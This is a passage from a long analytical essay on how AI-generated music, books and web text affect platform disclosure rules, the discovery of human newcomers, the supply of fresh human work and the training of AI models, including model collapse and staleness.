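The penalty for being caught matters more than good detection. If a concealer loses only what an honest AI user loses (*k* = 1 and *p* = 0), hiding is the better choice for everyone whose audience minds AI use at all, however accurate the detector, because there is always some chance of not being caught. Spotify's rule for personas comes close to this case. An artist who admits to being a persona drops out of the default recommendations at once, while one who keeps quiet drops out only after a review, and reviews start with larger audiences. The badge then reads "Likely AI Persona" instead of "AI Persona". Spotify's announcement mentions no other penalty, and the artist can still confess at that point. Spotify says it hopes artists will be open, but its rule gives a persona seeking a large audience little reason to be.

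Amazon's rule encourages honesty in a way that makes the answers almost useless to readers. According to Writeo, which sells tools to authors, shoppers never see the disclosure, and it doesn't affect a book's ranking or royalties. Amazon stepped up enforcement in April 2026 and can remove an undisclosed book without warning. In the model's terms, *f* is 1 and *p* is above zero, so disclosing is always the better choice. The remaining reason to hide AI use is fear of what Amazon may do with the answers later. When the rule began in 2023, Publishers Weekly found its purpose unclear and reported that Amazon had no plans to identify AI books publicly for the time being.

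Wu and colleagues find that mandatory disclosure suits a platform only while AI works are moderately good and moderately cheap. It always lowers creators' total profits, and it improves the average quality of works only if AI is worse than people. As AI improves, the platform's best penalty falls to zero and human creators eventually disappear from the model. That last result depends on the assumption that no audience pays extra for human work. A platform that wanted to keep newcomers for later years would also choose differently.

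For newcomers, the model's most doubtful assumption is that anyone the detector wrongly flags can always clear their name without effort or expense. A song with a few thousand streams a year earns its musician only a few dollars, so an appeal that takes an afternoon isn't worth making for the money, though it would be for a star. If appeals are a burden, the model understates the harm to beginners in particular. It also can't be used to estimate the size of that harm, because every creator in it makes one work and has no past.

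### Paying people to listen

Zou and Xu think audience trials will fail under a flood of machine-generated content, so they propose a way to judge works without using up the public's attention. Trusted people would pick out works worth enjoying for their own sake, and algorithms would spread the picks. The proposal is named after Bo Le, an ancient Chinese judge of horses. Zou and Xu guess that one careful expert viewing is worth hundreds or thousands of swipes.

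Medium, an American site for essays and articles, has run a similar program called Boost since 2023. Editors of publications on the site nominate stories, Medium's staff choose among them, and the algorithm shows the chosen ones to more readers. WeChat, the Chinese messaging and publishing app, invited Zou to help test its own version in October 2026, so Zou has some personal interest in the idea.

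Having people listen to new songs and judge them on quality, whether or not the newcomer used AI, avoids most of the hard cases, such as a good song with a synthetic voice. It could also be cheaper than it sounds, at least for music. If 95,000 songs arrive each day and last three minutes on average, about 600 people working eight hours could hear every one of them once. With 30 seconds for each song, about 100 people would be enough. Deezer has little more than 600 employees, so a full hearing would roughly double its staff, but a larger service could afford it. Short video would take more people, about 4,200 for ShareChat's 2 million posts a day at a minute each.

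Medium's version reaches fewer works because editors nominate only what they have come across. A newcomer then has to be known to an editor instead of to the public, which is easier but favours people with connections.

Curators also have a reason to avoid risky picks. Zou and Xu describe a reader's trust as a running estimate of how often a curator's picks turn out well. If a reader starts with no opinion and likes nine of the first ten picks, the estimate is 83 percent. Another good pick raises it to about 85 percent, and a bad one lowers it to 77 percent. A curator who recommends an unknown singer with a 60 percent chance of pleasing the reader can expect to lose trust, even if the singer might turn out to be the year's best. The same problem keeps film studios from casting unknown actors. A platform could reduce it by paying curators for newcomers who succeed later.

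Having many curators also gives a new singer more chances to be discovered. Suppose each curator has a 5 percent chance of liking a particular song. If 20 curators judge it independently, the chance that at least one likes it is 64 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single panel.

### The listener's right to like machines

A serious objection applies to all rules that exclude works because of who or what made them. If listeners enjoy a song and can't tell that a machine made it, a service that withholds it protects musicians from competition but leaves listeners worse off. Recorded music put many live performers out of work, and few people now wish records had been kept out of the shops. The rules may also hurt some of the newcomers they are meant to help, such as a poet who can't sing or afford a band. Spotify is fairly open about its aim, describing its programming as "elevating music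 from authentic artists building careers in music".

Human newcomers who are left out of recommendations complain that listeners can't search for a song they don't know exists. The usual reply, that listeners can still search for whatever they like, is true on Deezer and Spotify but doesn't solve this problem.

Surveys are better evidence of what listeners want, up to a point. Many people care who made a song, as some care whether a painting is a copy, and that is part of their taste too. But support for labels, at 80 percent, is much stronger than support for filters, at 45 percent, or the share who intend to skip AI songs, at 40 percent. Deezer now offers its users labels with a switch to filter out AI songs, which lets each listener choose. Excluding the songs by default makes that choice for the majority, who didn't say they would skip them.

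The strongest case for excluding machine-made songs from a music service's trial places is that the service would otherwise discover fewer outstanding singers. Filling those places with reliably pleasant machine-made songs would satisfy listeners now but leave less room to find such singers. This justifies reserving some first hearings for human newcomers, but not holding back a machine-made act that has already won an audience, because that act no longer needs a trial.

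Spotify's persona review starts with the invented singers who have the most listeners. That makes sense if the aim is to prevent deception, and a label alone would serve that aim. The spam filter probably helps newcomers more, because it acts on the many unknown tracks that would otherwise compete with theirs for a first hearing.

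## Whether people are making less new work

Some singers who never get a first hearing will stop recording, and other people may decide not to start. Enough of these decisions would reduce fresh human output, which is new work made by people, as opposed to old human work or machine-made work. But "shrinking human output" can refer to four different quantities: the amount of new work people make, the human share of everything published, the number of people publishing for the first time, and the amount of human work that AI developers can collect for training. They can move in different directions, as in this invented market:

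| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| New human works | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| New machine-made works | 0 | 1,800 |
| Human share of new works | 100% | 40% |
| First-time human creators | 300 | 250 |
| Human works open to AI developers | 900 | 700 |

People make 20 percent more work in the second year, but their share of the total falls to 40 percent. Fewer people start creating, so the increase comes from established creators. Developers can collect less because more websites block crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk.

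The human share of new work can fall without people making less, if total output grows fast enough. If the share falls from 100 to 40 percent, people make less than before only if total output is less than 2.5 times its earlier level. E-book releases on Amazon tripled while the share with AI text rose to about 60 percent, so the number of books without AI text did not fall.

### From fewer hearings to fewer works

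The argument that a flood reduces human output goes through several steps. Machine-made works lower a newcomer's odds of discovery, lower odds reduce the reward the newcomer can expect, and a smaller reward leads fewer people to start and more to give up. In a simple version, a person publishes if

$$pR + e > c$$

where *p* is the chance of discovery, *R* is what discovery would be worth, *e* is the value the person puts on the pleasure of making the work, and *c* is its cost in time and money.

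Suppose the chance of discovery is 2 in 1,000, discovery is worth $50,000 and the work costs $300. The expected reward is $100, so everyone who values the pleasure of the work at more than $200 publishes. If a flood halves the chance of discovery, the expected reward drops to $50, and people who value the pleasure at between $200 and $250 stop. Someone who values it at $400 publishes whatever the chance. If AI tools also cut the cost to $150, everyone who values the pleasure at more than $100 publishes, which is more people than before the flood.

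Machine-made songs lower *p* only if they reach the places where people look for something new, and Deezer keeps them out of those places. Writers on the web have a different problem, because readers who get an answer from an AI summary may not visit the page it came from. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) cites a randomised experiment on 1,065 desktop Chrome users, in which Google's AI summaries cut clicks on ordinary search results by 39.8 percent.

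For many musicians, the expected reward was already close to nothing. About a quarter of the tracks on streaming services got no plays in 2023, yet people kept uploading. Expectations probably matter more to people who earn a living from their work. Artists on the stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied began publishing fewer non-AI images before the site allowed AI images.

Creators may not upload much less when they lose attention. In Hu and colleagues' short-video experiment, small creators who gained views uploaded only slightly more. If creators respond as weakly to losing views, halving their views would cut uploads by about 3 percent. But they may respond more strongly to a loss than to a gain.

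### Illustrators who stopped sooner

Tools that make creating easier can also change how much effort people put into each work. Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, asked 219 professional and student artists to illustrate two passages from well-known novels, with up to 150 minutes for each. Of these, 51 chosen at random worked without AI both times. The other 168 could use an image generator, but only for the second picture. Experts who didn't know which artists had used AI scored the pictures and snapshots of them taken every 15 minutes.

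Artists using AI averaged 53 out of 100 within 15 minutes, a score that took an hour to reach without AI. After the first hour, extra time brought almost no improvement, and among artists who worked the full 150 minutes, the AI-assisted pictures were not measurably better. Access to AI cut working time by 24 minutes on average. About 77 percent of the artists spent less time on the AI-assisted picture than on their first one.

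Average quality rose slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. The second picture was worse for 36 percent of artists, most of whom had also stopped sooner. Chen and colleagues emphasise this figure, but it is weak evidence of harm, because about half of the artists would have done worse the second time if AI had made no difference. The evidence that artists put in less effort is stronger.

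Artists were more likely to stop working on a picture if the last 15 minutes had improved it little, whether or not they used AI. This supports the idea that creators adjust their effort to the results it brings, at least within one sitting. Artists who finish sooner can also make more pictures, so the number of works could rise while the human effort in each one falls.

AI also made it harder to tell which artists were good. In the group without AI, artists who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second (a correlation of 0.43). Among those who used AI, the correlation was only 0.13, so an editor would have learned little from an artist's hand-drawn picture about how good the AI-assisted one would be. The experiment took place in 2024, and a newer image generator might change these results.

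### When years of practice stop paying

Even creators who find an audience may find that years of practice no longer pay. Cao (2026), in *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection*, predicts this wherever buyers can't cheaply tell the work of trained people from generated work. Buyers check a work's origin only if

$$g \times \Delta q \geq c_v$$

where *g* measures how reliably a check separates the two kinds of work (from 0 to 1), *Δq* is how much more the trained person's work is worth, and *c_v* is the cost of checking one work.

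For example, suppose a magazine values a trained writer's article at $100 and a generated one at $40, and *g* is 0.5. Checking an article is then worth at most $30. If it costs $50, the editor skips it and pays everyone the average value. When trained writers supply 60 percent of the articles, the average is $76, and a writer whose costs are $70 can continue. When they supply 40 percent, the average is $64 and that writer leaves, which lowers the average for those who remain, a process Cao calls value collapse.

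Cao has good evidence that checking breaks down at high volume. In a sample of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, an AI conference, at least 50 contained made-up citations that three to five reviewers had missed. Papers reporting simple statistical links in NHANES, an American health survey, increased about 47-fold around the time chatbots spread, and hundreds of them analysed the same pairs of variables. So the number of papers can rise sharply without adding much new knowledge.

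Neither example shows trained people leaving. Cao also cites an estimate that employment among early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI fell by 16 percent relative to others. That estimate is more relevant, but it covers many kinds of work besides the arts.

The model fits listeners less well than it fits editors who can't judge an article, because someone who plays a song finds out whether they like it. If years of practice make better songs, trained singers will keep more of the people who hear them, even on a service that treats human-made and machine-made music the same. They lose out mainly at the first hearing, when listeners can't yet tell the songs apart. If machine-made songs become just as good, trained singers will lose income, but listeners would be harmed only later, if fewer people learned to make music that machines couldn't.

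Cao says platforms reward works regardless of source, and cites Spotify's statement that disclosing AI use doesn't lower a song's ranking. Spotify's rule on AI personas and Tidal's refusal to pay for fully AI-generated tracks are exceptions.

### Questions that programmers no longer post

The amount of new human work has fallen most dramatically on the programmers' site Stack Overflow. PPC Land gives these counts from the site's public database:

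| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016 (the peak year) | 2,183,926 |
| 2020 | 1,855,259 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

A separate count in Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* shows that the decline started before generative AI. Between 2016 and 2022 the number of questions fell by about 8 percent a year. At that pace the site would have received about a million questions in 2025, or about 820,000 at the steeper pace of 2020 to 2022. It received 109,000. Many users had long complained about hostile moderation, but that can't explain why the decline sped up so much after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

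Original questions at first seemed to escape the decline in routine ones, but they have since fallen by at least 96 percent. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study of 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023 by Sharma and Li, who counted a question as new if its combination of topic tags had never appeared before. Around ChatGPT's debut, such questions rose by 3.9 percent, or about 1,672 a month, which implies a starting level of roughly 43,000 a month. In July 2026, people posted only 1,442 questions of all kinds on the site.

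The drop in questions on Stack Overflow shows that AI can sharply reduce what people publish, but it offers little support for the argument that people make less new work because it is harder to get discovered. Few of the programmers who stopped posting were looking for an audience, and machine-made questions didn't crowd them out. Many now ask a chatbot instead of posting in public, so they may have as many questions as ever.

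Creative markets have changed much less. The number of tracks that Deezer doesn't flag as machine-made has stayed roughly level, and so have ordinary submissions to Clarkesworld. On the stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied, AI reduced the number of new non-AI images by about a fifth.

### The machine-written share of the web

Several groups have estimated how much of the web AI now writes. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) covers an analysis by Graphite, a marketing agency, of articles and lists. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled websites from the Internet Archive, a library of saved web pages. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used Common Crawl, a public archive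 that AI developers draw on for training data.

| Source | What it covers | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | new English articles and lists, early 2025 to March 2026 | about 50% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | new English websites, mid-2025 | about 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | over a third |
| Bestvater and colleagues | all English pages, old and new, July 2026 | 10% |
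| Visokay and colleagues | all English-only pages, old and new, August 2026 | 33% |
| Visokay and colleagues | all pages in any language, August 2026 | 24% |

All of these figures include some pages that people wrote with AI help or had AI edit, so people contributed more than the table suggests. The "over a third" figure is also based on a small part of the web, because only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a publication date, according to the Pew Research Center.

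Researchers detect AI text mainly in two ways. Open Pangram is a language model that its developers trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing. Binoculars needs no labelled examples and scores a text by how predictable it is to a pair of language models. Visokay and colleagues ran Open Pangram on 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026, and Binoculars on those that contained English. Few people used AI writing tools before 2022, so they treated every flag on an older page as a false alarm. By this test, Open Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of English-only pages. On a set of benchmarks, it caught about 72.5 percent of fully AI-generated English text. In simplified form, the correction for both kinds of error is

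$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false-alarm rate}}$$

If the detector flags 30 percent of English-only pages, the formula gives a true share of 37.5 percent.

The two estimates for all English pages, 10 percent and 33 percent, come from the same archive. Bestvater and colleagues used Open Pangram alone, while Visokay and colleagues combined it with Binoculars. Bestvater and colleagues also didn't correct for missed pages. They flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, so correcting for both false flags and missed pages would raise their 10 percent only to about 13 percent if the detector still catches 72.5 percent of AI pages. The corrected share would reach 33 percent only if the detector caught about 28 percent. That is possible, because a stricter setting would miss more pages that AI had only lightly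 edited. Both teams find that the share is rising, but its level is uncertain by a factor of about three.

Corrections like these work for large groups of pages but can't show who wrote a particular text. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it as AI-generated. The author denies using AI.

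The AI share of new articles in Graphite's data has been flat since early 2025, but the AI share of all pages in Visokay's data grew faster after that, by 8.1 percentage points a year compared with 4.6 over the previous two years. If the AI share of all new pages had levelled off too, growth in the overall share should have slowed as it caught up. AI text is therefore probably still spreading, either on pages that Graphite leaves out, such as business sites, or because owners are using AI to rewrite old pages.

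Nearly four-fifths of the growth came from the least connected sites, which few important sites link to. They include small businesses, local groups and personal pages. AI text appeared on about 27.5 percent of pages in the least connected group and 11.6 percent in the most connected one. New authors on Amazon also use AI more than established ones do. Counting only work without AI text therefore leaves out more of newcomers' work than of established authors' work.

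### Counting new people

First-time authors and artists are harder to count than works. Pen names and mass producers make the Amazon figures harder to interpret. The number of artists publishing non-AI images on the site Goldberg and Lam studied fell 22 percent, but that figure includes established artists as well as new ones.

Stack Overflow provides firmer evidence, because each question has one author. The site received 1,442 questions in July 2026, so at most 1,442 people, including first-time askers, can have posted one. In an average month of 2022, it received about 111,000. The number of people asking must have fallen since then, unless each person in 2022 asked an average of about 77 questions a month, which isn't credible. Newcomers had a hard time there even before this. In a sample of 968 posts by new users, which PPC Land also mentions, 49 percent were closed, got no response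 or were voted down without explanation.

### Sites that turn crawlers away

A website can list the crawlers it doesn't want in a file called robots.txt. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), 10.6 percent of the million most popular sites and 25.2 percent of the top thousand fully blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, in August and September 2025. The share of sites blocking it had risen since OpenAI announced the crawler in 2023, while the share blocking Google's search crawler had stayed the same.

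News publishers block crawlers much more often. *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that 79 percent of almost 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 percent of reputable news sites with a robots.txt file blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites.

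Ordinary sites rarely opt out of AI training. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, checked 3.4 million sites in five European countries in October 2026 and found that between 0.7 percent (Germany) and 3.8 percent (the Czech Republic) had opted out. Often the owners hadn't made that choice. Default settings on shop-building and hosting platforms accounted for 78 percent of the Czech opt-outs. When a company opts its customers out by default, 60 to 95 percent of their sites stay opted out, but when owners have to switch the setting on, at most 2.1 percent do. So whether AI developers can collect a newcomer's work may depend mostly on the company that hosts it.

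Default settings are moving towards blocking AI training crawlers. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, announced in *Your site, your rules* (2026) that from 15 September 2026 it would block these crawlers by default on new customers' pages that carry advertisements, while still letting search crawlers in. On that date, Cloudflare introduced further controls, described in *Have it both ways* (2026), that let sites refuse training and stay visible in search, under a model shared with Apple, Google and Microsoft. A newcomer's site needs search engines to bring it readers, so these controls remove a good reason not to block training crawlers.

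Blocking also distorts estimates of the human share of the web. Common Crawl collects only pages that its crawler is allowed to fetch, and 9.5 percent of the top million sites block it. Suppose 70 of 100 pages are human-written and 30 are machine-made. If the sites behind 20 of the human pages block the crawler, the AI share of the archive rises from 30 to 37.5 percent with no change in what is published. The most connected sites have the least AI text and popular sites block the most, so blocking probably does inflate the AI share, though the effect should be smaller than in this example.

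Of the four quantities, the human share has fallen most widely, in web text, e-books and music uploads. Developers' access to human work has fallen mainly on news sites and the most popular websites. People are publishing far less on Stack Overflow and somewhat fewer stock images, but there is no clear fall in books or music. The number of newcomers has certainly dropped on Stack Overflow, but in the arts it may have risen or fallen.

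## What less new human work means for training AI models

Developers train AI models on text, pictures and music collected in bulk. People made nearly all of this material until about 2022, but a growing share now comes from earlier models. This could harm later models through model collapse or staleness. Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. A stale model may keep all its variety but still reflect the songs and slang of five years ago. Most research is about collapse, but staleness is more relevant to new human creators.

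### Training on a model's own output

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023 and published their results in a journal in 2024. They trained a series of language models, each only on the output of the one before, and the models quickly got worse. According to *Synthetic Data Distorts Models*, mixing in even 10 percent of real data, not generated by a model, slowed the decline considerably.

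A normal curve shows the mechanism without any language. Suppose a model learns only the tempo of songs, by fitting a normal curve to the tempos of 100 human songs. It then generates 100 tempos from that curve, the next model fits a curve to those, and so on. The usual fit calculates the variance, a measure of spread, around the sample's own average. That average is always a little closer to the sample than the true average is, so each fit loses 1 percent of the variance on average. After 100 rounds the expected variance is

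$$\left(1-\frac{1}{100}\right)^{100} \approx 0.37$$

or about 37 percent of the original. Most runs do worse than that. A few keep a wide spread by luck and pull the average up, while the median run ends with about 13 percent. The centre of the curve also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

The standard statistical correction for the lost 1 percent is to divide by 99 instead of 100. This keeps the average variance across runs at 100 percent but doesn't prevent collapse. Qiao, Du and colleagues (2026) use the corrected formula in *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* and show that the variance still shrinks to zero in almost every run. With 100 samples, the median run keeps about 36 percent of its original variance after 100 rounds.

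### Adding to the human data instead of replacing it

In these examples, each model's training data is discarded before the next model is trained. Developers don't do that, because old web pages and books remain available. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared what happens when new synthetic data replaces the existing data in each round and when it is added to everything collected so far.

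Researchers trained small language models on 470 million tokens (words or parts of words) of simple children's stories. Each model then generated an equally large set of stories to train the next. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the error on test stories rose with every round, and by the eighth round a model was producing words such as "possibilitant". The error stayed level or fell when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones instead. This held for four model sizes and for both settings of how random the generated text was.

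The added data also made the training set larger, which could have explained the difference. So the researchers ran a version in which the synthetic data grew at the same pace, but without the original stories. The models still got worse, but more slowly.

They explain the result with a simple linear model. Each new batch of synthetic data carries some random error from the model that produced it. If that batch is the whole training set, all of its error goes into the next model. If it is one of ten equal batches, it shifts the next model by only a tenth as much, which adds only a hundredth as much to the squared error. The total error, as a multiple of the first model's, is then a sum that depends on how developers use the data:

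| Training data for each new model | After 2 models | After 10 | After 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest synthetic batch only | 2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| Synthetic data only, one batch larger each time | 1.5 | 2.9 | 5.2 | none |
| All data so far, including the original | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |

The last row is the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which never exceeds π²/6. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this limit to other statistical models.

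The same sum rescues the normal curve. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Collapse or Thrive?*, found that if nobody discards any data, the expected variance settles at this fraction of the original, where *n* is the number of samples per round:

$$\frac{\sin(\pi/\sqrt{n})}{\pi/\sqrt{n}}$$

With 100 samples it is 98.4 percent, against 37 percent and still falling when each round replaces the last.

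Severe collapse requires a developer to discard the human data, but adding machine-generated data to it also makes models worse. A model with 1.64 times the first model's error is still a worse model, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that the final model does less well than one trained only on real data. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' test with pictures of faces, models that kept all the data still got slowly worse. They kept producing both men and women but stopped producing less common details such as glasses.

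Developers also can't keep training on an ever-growing pile of data. Kazdan and colleagues tested a compromise in which each model trains on a fixed-size sample of everything collected so far, and found that models declined slowly instead of suddenly. According to *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024), developers would need exponentially less synthetic data than real data to keep later models close to the first one. Gerstgrasser and colleagues reached a much less strict conclusion because they require only that the error stop growing.

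GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, so the "real" data in the language experiment was also synthetic. This doesn't affect the comparison between replacing data and adding to it, but it means the experiment never started from the full variety of human writing.

### Filters that prefer the average

Developers usually train on only the data that looks good to them. Qiao and colleagues show that this selection can bring collapse back even when developers keep all the old data. In their model, each round keeps only the synthetic samples nearest to a preferred target. As a result, the centre of the fitted curve moves to the target and its variance shrinks towards zero.

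In the tempo example, suppose each round keeps the half of the generated songs whose tempos are closest to the current average and adds them to all the earlier data in batches of equal size. The variance in tempo falls to about 14 percent of its original value after ten rounds and 2 percent after 100. Without the filter, it would stay above 98 percent.

New human work limits the loss of variance. If half of every new batch consists of unfiltered human songs with the original spread, the variance settles at about 54 percent of its original level. If only a tenth does, it settles at about 11 percent. If developers apply the same filter to the human songs, keeping only the half nearest to the average, the variance settles at 8 percent even when half of each batch is human. In this example, whether the unusual human songs get through the filter matters more than how many human songs there are.

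Qiao and colleagues consider hospitals and banks, each of which can check synthetic records only against its own patients or customers. They propose that such institutions build a shared reference without exchanging the records. Music and fiction would need a reference that includes the work of unknown people.

### Staleness

In all these calculations human taste stands still. If it moves, a model can fall behind without losing any variety. Suppose listeners' preferred tempo rises by 1 unit, and a share *h* of the new songs comes from people who have followed the change. The rest come from a model that learned the old tempo. A new model that fits the new songs lands at

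$$h \times 1 + (1-h) \times 0 = h$$

so if a tenth of the new songs are human, the model makes up only a tenth of the change. After seven rounds of this it has covered about half the distance. If taste moves by another unit every round, the model settles at a constant (1 − *h*)/*h* units behind. With half the new songs human, that is 1 unit, and with a tenth it is 9.

Keeping all the old data prevents collapse but makes staleness worse. If ten old batches are already in the pool and half of the new one is human, the model moves by less than 0.05 instead of 0.5. A developer can give recent data more weight, but recent data also contains most of the synthetic work. To avoid both problems, the developer has to pick out the recent human work. A filter that passes 90 percent of human songs and 10 percent of machine-made ones would raise the human share from a tenth to a half and cut the lag from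 9 units to 1.

Because *h* is a share, a flood of machine-made works can lower it even if people make as much as ever. The fall in human posts on sites like Stack Overflow also lowers it, but for songs and books the growth in machine-made works is the larger cause.

The formula overstates the lag because it treats machine-made songs as containing nothing new, even though people write the prompts and choose which results to publish. A poet who sets new lyrics to music with Suno adds fresh human taste to the data, but a detector would remove the song. The formula also doesn't distinguish newcomers from established artists, who can follow a change in taste just as well. Newcomers' work matters more if new styles often start among people without an audience to disappoint, which seems likely but is hard to measure.

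### How discovery shapes the training data

New human work can keep AI models from going stale only if developers collect it and keep it in their training data, and their methods often favour work that already has an audience. OpenAI built the training set for GPT-2, its 2019 language model, from web pages linked in Reddit posts that had received at least three points from other users. For GPT-3, it trained a program to recognise text similar to that collection and used it to choose pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive. Common Crawl also visits well-linked sites more thoroughly.

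Later filters rely less on popularity. For FineWeb-Edu, an open collection from 2024, Hugging Face had a language model score sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Hugging Face then trained a smaller program on those scores and kept the pages that the program scored 3 or higher. The leading developers don't publish their current filters, so open collections like this one are the best guide to them.

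A filter of this kind is fairer to unknown writers because it scores the text itself. A good explanation of tides can pass even if nobody has linked to it. But a first short story on a personal website would probably fail, as would most song lyrics, because they don't teach anything. A program that learns from past judgments of quality also has a target in Qiao and colleagues' sense, and work unlike any of the judged examples is far from that target.

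When developers select training data by popularity, they leave out human work that audiences haven't discovered. In the earlier example of first listens, 50,000 machine-made songs cut the number of human songs that anyone heard from 50,000 to about 25,000. A developer who collected every song with at least one listener would get half as many human songs, even though people had made just as many, and about 25,000 machine-made songs in their place. Real thresholds would be higher, and a threshold of 1,000 plays a year would exclude most tracks on streaming services.

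Training on less new human work can in turn make it harder for newcomers to be discovered. If models learn mostly from work that has already succeeded, they will produce more work like it, and a recommendation system trained on the same material may rate unfamiliar styles poorly. No study has measured this whole feedback loop.

### How far AI ideas fall short of human variety

*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest measurement of how varied current models' output is. The researchers collected ideas for new college student products priced under $50 from GPT-4 and from people in a product design course, then asked potential customers how likely they would be to buy each one.

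The AI ideas were better on average and seven times as likely to rank in the top 10 percent. Smoother wording didn't explain this, because human ideas did no better when AI rewrote them in its own style. But the AI ideas were more similar in meaning, and customers rated them slightly less novel. The researchers reanalysed three earlier studies of AI and creativity and found less variety among the AI ideas in all of them.

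Newer models produced more varied ideas than older ones, though still less varied than people's. Asking a model to reason step by step increased variety, as did having it play randomly chosen characters or pooling ideas from several companies' models. In one of the most successful methods, people identified unmet needs and AI proposed solutions.

Increasing the number of AI ideas from 100 to 1,000 also closed much of the gap. The larger set covered nearly as much ground as the human ideas, though the models still had trouble reaching some areas that people had explored. Developers can therefore get more variety from a model by generating more ideas, but audiences can't benefit as easily, because somebody has to look through 1,000 ideas to get the variety that a smaller human set already has.

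Product ideas for students are very different from novels, and a lack of variety in a model's answers doesn't prove that its training data lacked variety. Later stages of training, which teach a model to give answers that people rate highly, may also reduce the variety of its answers. Fresh human work would do less to fix a lack of variety caused by those stages.

### Are models getting worse?

If a shortage of human data or a flood of synthetic data were already holding models back, their progress in predicting text should have slowed. Researchers have worried about the supply of text for some time. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, its second on 2 trillion and its third on 15 trillion, according to Gerstgrasser and colleagues. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that around 300 trillion tokens of usable public human text were available, and expected developers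 to use them all up sometime between 2026 and 2032.

Newcomers' work could hardly change that date. The lyrics of 95,000 songs a day, at 400 tokens each, come to about 14 billion tokens a year, less than 0.1 percent of what Meta used to train its third Llama model. A hundred thousand e-books a month, at 65,000 tokens each, would add about half a percent of that training total each year. If newcomers' work is valuable to developers, it is because the work is new.

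OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the company's record of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The measure is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and *N* is the number of tokens in the test. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and *p* is the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Lower values of *L* mean better predictions.

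Cotra, Denain and Cunningham of the evaluation group METR report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token used to rise by about 2 percent a year and now rises by about 17 percent.

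This is strong evidence that synthetic text on the web has not stopped pretraining from improving. There is some doubt about how to interpret the change of pace. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), forum user gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once, so part of the jump was catching up. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test set was small and that OpenAI may not have adjusted for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. None of these points suggests that models were getting worse.

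But the record is weak evidence about creative work, because the test text was OpenAI's own code. A model could get much better at predicting code while learning nothing new about songs. The test set was also fixed, which makes comparisons between models fair. But a fixed test can't show whether a model has fallen behind, because that would appear only on text written later.

The loss is also an average, so it can hide a decline in how well a model predicts rare kinds of writing. Suppose 1 percent of the test text is unusual, and a new model assigns the correct tokens there only 37 percent of the probability that the old model did. The average loss would rise by 0.01, which even the slow progress of 2022 to 2025 would have offset in under six months.

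### What could replace fresh human work

Developers who run short of fresh human work on the open web can buy it. *GenAI vs. Human Creators* (Ai, Simchi-Levi and Xu, 2025) cites a deal in which OpenAI reportedly paid about $250 million for data from The Wall Street Journal. Such deals make the origin of the work clear, since a publisher usually knows who wrote its articles. But they leave out newcomers whom no publisher has taken on. A licence for a major label's catalogue, for example, covers only the artists the label has signed, few of whom are newcomers.

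A developer could also pay people to write. At $200 each, 10,000 short stories would cost $2 million, which is small next to the reported Wall Street Journal deal. The stories would be recent, and they could come from writers without an audience. But the developer decides what to ask for, so it may miss work that nobody thought to request.

Synthetic data is the cheapest substitute for new human work. Qiao and colleagues accept that a perfect checker, able to tell good synthetic samples from bad ones, could stabilise training and might even produce a better model than real data alone. Checkers come closest to this when there is a right answer. When they judge taste, they select for a preferred target, so the variance shrinks, as in the tempo example. A filter can also only choose among what a model has already produced, so the filtered data can't reflect later changes in taste.

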